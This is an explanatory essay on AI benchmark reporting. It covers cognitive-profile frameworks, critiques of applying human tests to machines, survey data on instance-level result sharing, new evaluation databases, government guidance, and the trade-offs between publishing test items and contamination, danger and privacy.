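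The human comparison was much weaker than the framework requires. Five people tried the games, and all five found the battle games easy. That is enough to show that the rules make sense, but not to calculate a percentile. The co-author also doubts that success at the games would carry over to real work. The competition's tests might go into a profile, but someone still has to give them to a representative sample of adults.

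### Ten scores are still averages

Like the 2023 proposal, the profile keeps different abilities separate, so excellent reasoning cannot make up for poor attention. But the evaluator still has to combine many results within each faculty, so a good memory for facts could hide a poor memory for particular events. The framework divides each faculty into smaller abilities, which an evaluator could report separately, but the headline profile would not show them.

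Burnell and colleagues say that adding up task scores is the simplest option but that item response theory might be better. Item response theory uses the full table of right and wrong answers to estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A test-taker has a 50% chance on a question that matches their ability and a 73% chance on one that is one unit easier. With these estimates, missing an easy question while getting a hard one right provides information that a total score leaves out.

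Burden and colleagues had rejected this approach in 2023 because the estimates can shift whenever someone adds new systems or questions. Setting the difficulties once, from the answers of a fixed sample of people, would help. But some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI systems, as Burnell and colleagues point out, so difficulties based on people's answers may be wrong for AI systems.

Burnell's complaint about GPT-4's bar exam percentile also applies here, because ten percentiles don't show which questions a system got wrong. None of the three stages includes publishing the results on each instance.

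### Do human tests fit machines?

Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has warned against assuming that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, she argues that human tests often rest on assumptions that fail for AI. A person who passes a professional exam is unlikely to have memorised millions of similar questions, but a language model may have come close to doing so.

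Mitchell's evidence includes a study of letter puzzles, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had beaten or nearly matched people on four sets of reasoning problems, including puzzles of this kind. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the puzzles by reordering the alphabet or replacing letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

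In another study, Mitchell's group asked people and models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. When their answers were right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle. Low scores could also mislead. Models given the puzzles as images sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid, and a reasoning score would have counted their wrong answers as failures to reason.

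Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They say that some human abilities may be irrelevant to AI systems, that AI systems will have abilities people lack, and that a test may fail to isolate its target. For instance, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. But the framework covers what a system can accomplish and not how, while Mitchell thinks evaluators need to investigate how a system gets its answers in order to predict when it will fail.

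That disagreement matters less if scores turn out to predict performance on real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence that human test scores predict how people do in education and employment. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalent research on their ten faculties still needs to be done. Until then, a low planning score is a reason to suspect that a system will struggle with long projects, but someone would need to check whether it does.

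They say a profile cannot replace testing a system on the job it will do, which they call "absolutely critical" before deployment. They also want evaluators to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A system could be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and still take risks with a customer's money that the customer would not have agreed to.

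## Should every test instance be published, and how much is published now?

Burnell and colleagues wrote that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully report their results, citing a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), *State of the Art*. The survey covered 400 papers, 325 of them empirical, from two leading conference series, AAAI and IJCAI. All of the papers appeared between 2013 and 2016, before today's language models existed.

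Gundersen and Kjensmo asked 16 questions about how well each paper documented its work. One was whether the researchers had shared their results, meaning the experiment's output, such as the class a program assigned to each example. A table of accuracies evidently did not count, since nearly every empirical paper has one. The 4% is therefore a reasonable measure of the share of papers that came close to Burnell's third guideline, which is to publish everything recorded on each instance.

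That share is about 13 papers, and sampling error alone means the true share could be between 2% and 6%. Other kinds of sharing were already common, with 49% of papers releasing at least some data. Burnell and colleagues called the analysis recent in 2023, but the newest papers in it were seven years old by then.

### What researchers have released since

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues held up as an example the HELM collection of tests, whose developers had released instance-level results for a variety of models across the entire benchmark. Two projects from 2026 try to make such releases standard practice by collecting results from many sources in one format.

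*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, a public database. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper cites the *Science* article for the point that people often need results on each instance to understand why scores differ. The database's format has a second file for these instance-level results, which can hold the prompt, the output and the score.

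The second file is optional because requiring it would have excluded most existing results. Probably only a minority of records have one, because about 71% of the evaluation runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. A score copied from a paper has no instance-level results attached unless the researchers released them elsewhere.

Even basic facts about the tests are often missing. In more than 98% of runs, the record does not identify the service that ran the model. Such details can change a model's score substantially. LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the evaluators used different testing software.

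Batzner and colleagues also checked some of HELM's official results by rerunning three models on fourteen of its benchmarks and comparing the scores instance by instance. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, a model called Pythia had officially scored zero, and the official file showed that its answers were blank. In the rerun, Pythia answered and scored low but above zero. Someone who saw only the official average, and not the blank answers, would have concluded that Pythia could not reason at all.

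A third benchmark could not be compared because the order of the data had changed, so the same instructions selected different test examples. Comparing only the two averages would not have revealed this either.

The other project is OpenEval, a database that Jiang and colleagues (2026) built to support the argument in their paper's title, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. Each entry is organised around a test instance. The database has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 instances, but coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

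These projects show that large-scale release is practical. They can't update the 4% figure, because they collect what people have already made public and don't measure how much stays private.

### What developers report

The best evidence on companies is indirect. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results, many of them from Every Eval Ever. It checked whether the results were reported with the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

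In 180 cases, both the developer and an independent group had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The independent groups' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some settings may be missing only from the database, since a company could have stated them in a document that nobody copied over. Settings are also separate from instance-level results, and a company could publish either without the other.

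Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than five points. Three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. With each organisation's result on every problem, a reader could see whether the lowest score came from stricter marking, answers that were cut off, or real mistakes.

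Companies contribute little to Every Eval Ever directly. Google DeepMind, Burnell's employer, is the listed source of 108 of roughly 230,000 runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed at all. This is partly because of where volunteers looked, and companies' scores can also be included through papers and leaderboards. But the people with the most to disclose work at a few companies, since five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

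Burnell later co-wrote PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards, which Reuel and colleagues cite. Registration would let readers check which features the evaluator had named beforehand. Evaluation Cards has a space for a link to a registration, but that space was empty throughout the collection.

### What governments ask for

Official guidance so far is mostly voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the agency wants to encourage voluntary adoption of practices that make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. A separate NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommends statistical models that estimate,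 among other things, how difficult each question is. Evaluators need instance-level results to fit these models, but they could do so without publishing those results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Instance-level results would help to demonstrate all three, but a developer could give them to a regulator without publishing them.

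*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) wrote for the same network, recommends transparency by default. It says evaluators should publish at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The list does not include results on each instance. The paper also recommends withholding dangerous test material, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and test sets that could end up in training data.

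### Why evaluators keep tests private

Contamination is the most common objection to publishing test instances. If a model has trained on the questions, its score no longer predicts how it will do on new ones. Developers can try to filter known tests out of their training data, and some test designers add a "canary string", distinctive text that makes copies easier to find. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that public material is hard to keep out of training data, and that developers can use a released test to generate similar practice questions. It concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the test, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

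Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent and to detect. A developer cannot filter out questions it has never seen, and outsiders cannot investigate a suspicious score without the questions and answers. This argument is good for careful developers but weaker for a developer that wants a high score, because it could use the published list to find training material.

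Contamination is a reason to keep new tests private, but it doesn't justify releasing only the average score on a public benchmark. MMLU's questions, for example, are already public, so publishing which of them a model got wrong exposes no new questions.

Some tests could be dangerous to publish even if no AI system ever trained on them. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, may contain detailed questions and correct answers that would help a person build one. For such tests, the Canadian department suggests publishing an account of how the evaluators made and checked the dataset, along with descriptive data and perhaps some invented examples.

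Burnell's position has moved towards private tests. The fourth guideline of 2023 was that evaluators should make information about every instance available so that any researcher could do a follow-up analysis. The 2026 cognitive framework relies instead on held-out tests and an independent audit. In it, Burnell and colleagues say that many good benchmarks are fully public and so may not give a reliable signal.

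The two positions don't formally conflict, since the guideline covers correct answers and features but doesn't explicitly require the questions. In practice, anyone who doubted a result could check it under the 2023 proposal, whereas most people would have to rely on the auditor under the 2026 framework.

### Four levels of disclosure

Evaluators can release scores, features, and full questions and outputs separately, and can give auditors more than they give the public. Much of the conflict over publication comes from treating it as all or nothing.

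| Who receives what | What they can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public: a score for each instance | The average, its margin of error, and whether two systems fail on the same instances | Which kinds of instance cause failures |
| Public: scores and instance features | Breakdowns, and the effect of different weights | Features that nobody recorded, or whether the labels are right |
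| Public: full questions and outputs too | The answer key, the marking, and new explanations for failures | Whether later systems have trained on the test |
| Auditors only: everything | All of the above, on the public's behalf | The public cannot check the auditor's work |

Outsiders can find suspect questions from a table of which questions each model got right, even if the questions themselves are unpublished. Jiang and colleagues took the results of 66 models on 567 MMLU questions and calculated, for each question, the correlation between a model's score on it and its total score on the others. A good question should separate strong models from weak ones, and one had a correlation of 0.84. Others had correlations near zero or negative, and a negative correlation means that models that did better on the rest of the test tended to do worse on that question. Outsiders would still have to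 read a question to learn whether it was ambiguous or its answer key was wrong.

Publishing the correct answers along with the results can reveal more. One of the tests in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning problems, is supposed to measure deduction. A typical problem says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the problems by which models tended to get them right, and found three groups. All 240 problems with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all of those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Most of the problems in the third had the answer "mouse" or "cat". The scores therefore seem to depend on which animal a model tends to name as well as on its ability to deduce.

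The grouping needed only the scores, and the explanation needed only the correct answers. If the questions are private, a list showing that the answer to problem 412 is "sheep" would give a future model almost nothing to learn from. The fourth guideline asks for this kind of information, and evaluators could often release it without revealing the questions. Releasing features requires more care, because a very detailed description of a question may be enough to write a close copy.

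Outputs are harder to release than scores. A model often repeats the question in its answer, and the answer to a dangerous question may be more harmful than the question itself. The third guideline, which asks for outputs and traces, is therefore harder to reconcile with a private test than the fourth. But it was the outputs that exposed Pythia's blank answers. An evaluator could instead publish a label for each output, such as "blank", "refused" or "wrong answer", which would have been enough to catch that fault.

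### Partial release, delay and audit

Evaluators can also publish some of a test's questions in full and keep the rest private. Suppose they split 400 questions at random into public and private halves, and a later model gets 90% of the public questions right but only 75% of the private ones. The margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 7 points, so contamination is a likely explanation, whereas a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Outsiders can inspect the style and quality of the public questions, while the private ones still give an uncontaminated score. The Canadian department recommends this kind of control.

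Jiang and colleagues also accept publication after a fixed delay, which would let outsiders check old claims once the test has been retired. This would come too late for a hospital choosing a system today, but evaluators who know their work will become public have a reason to be careful.

If a test has to stay private, the remaining option is an audit. The Canadian department thinks impartial bodies, including members of the government network, are well suited to holding private tests. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

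An auditor can read the questions, check the marking and look for shortcuts, but may not think of every explanation for the results. A researcher with another explanation, such as the dark clothes in the road example, would have to persuade the auditor to test it. Auditors could accept such requests and publish the resulting breakdowns, though each would reveal a little more about the test.

Private tests also make it harder for evaluators to choose which test to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to keep questions or answers private to reduce contamination, but also to read a benchmark's questions where possible and check whether others have reported results on it. Both checks are difficult if every good test is private. A test also stops being entirely private once evaluators use it on a model that runs on a company's servers,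 because they have to send the questions there.

### Cost, privacy and commercial incentives

Releasing results costs much less than producing them again. Evaluators already have the model's responses when they calculate an average, so the extra work is in converting, checking and uploading the files. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the more expensive tests of AI agents. However, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining a shared database takes continuing effort from many groups.

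Privacy limits some releases more than others. A hospital could usually publish a list of right and wrong diagnoses without names. If it added each patient's age, rare disease and date of treatment, someone might be able to identify the patients. The details that make a breakdown of medical results useful can also identify people, so an auditor may be the only outsider who should see them all.

Commercial incentives are harder to deal with. Burnell worried in 2023 that companies would hide their models' failures, and that concern applies even to a bare list of instance-level scores. A company could publish such a list without revealing how it built its model, and with little risk of contamination if the questions stay private. A company that still withholds it may not want customers and competitors to count its model's mistakes.
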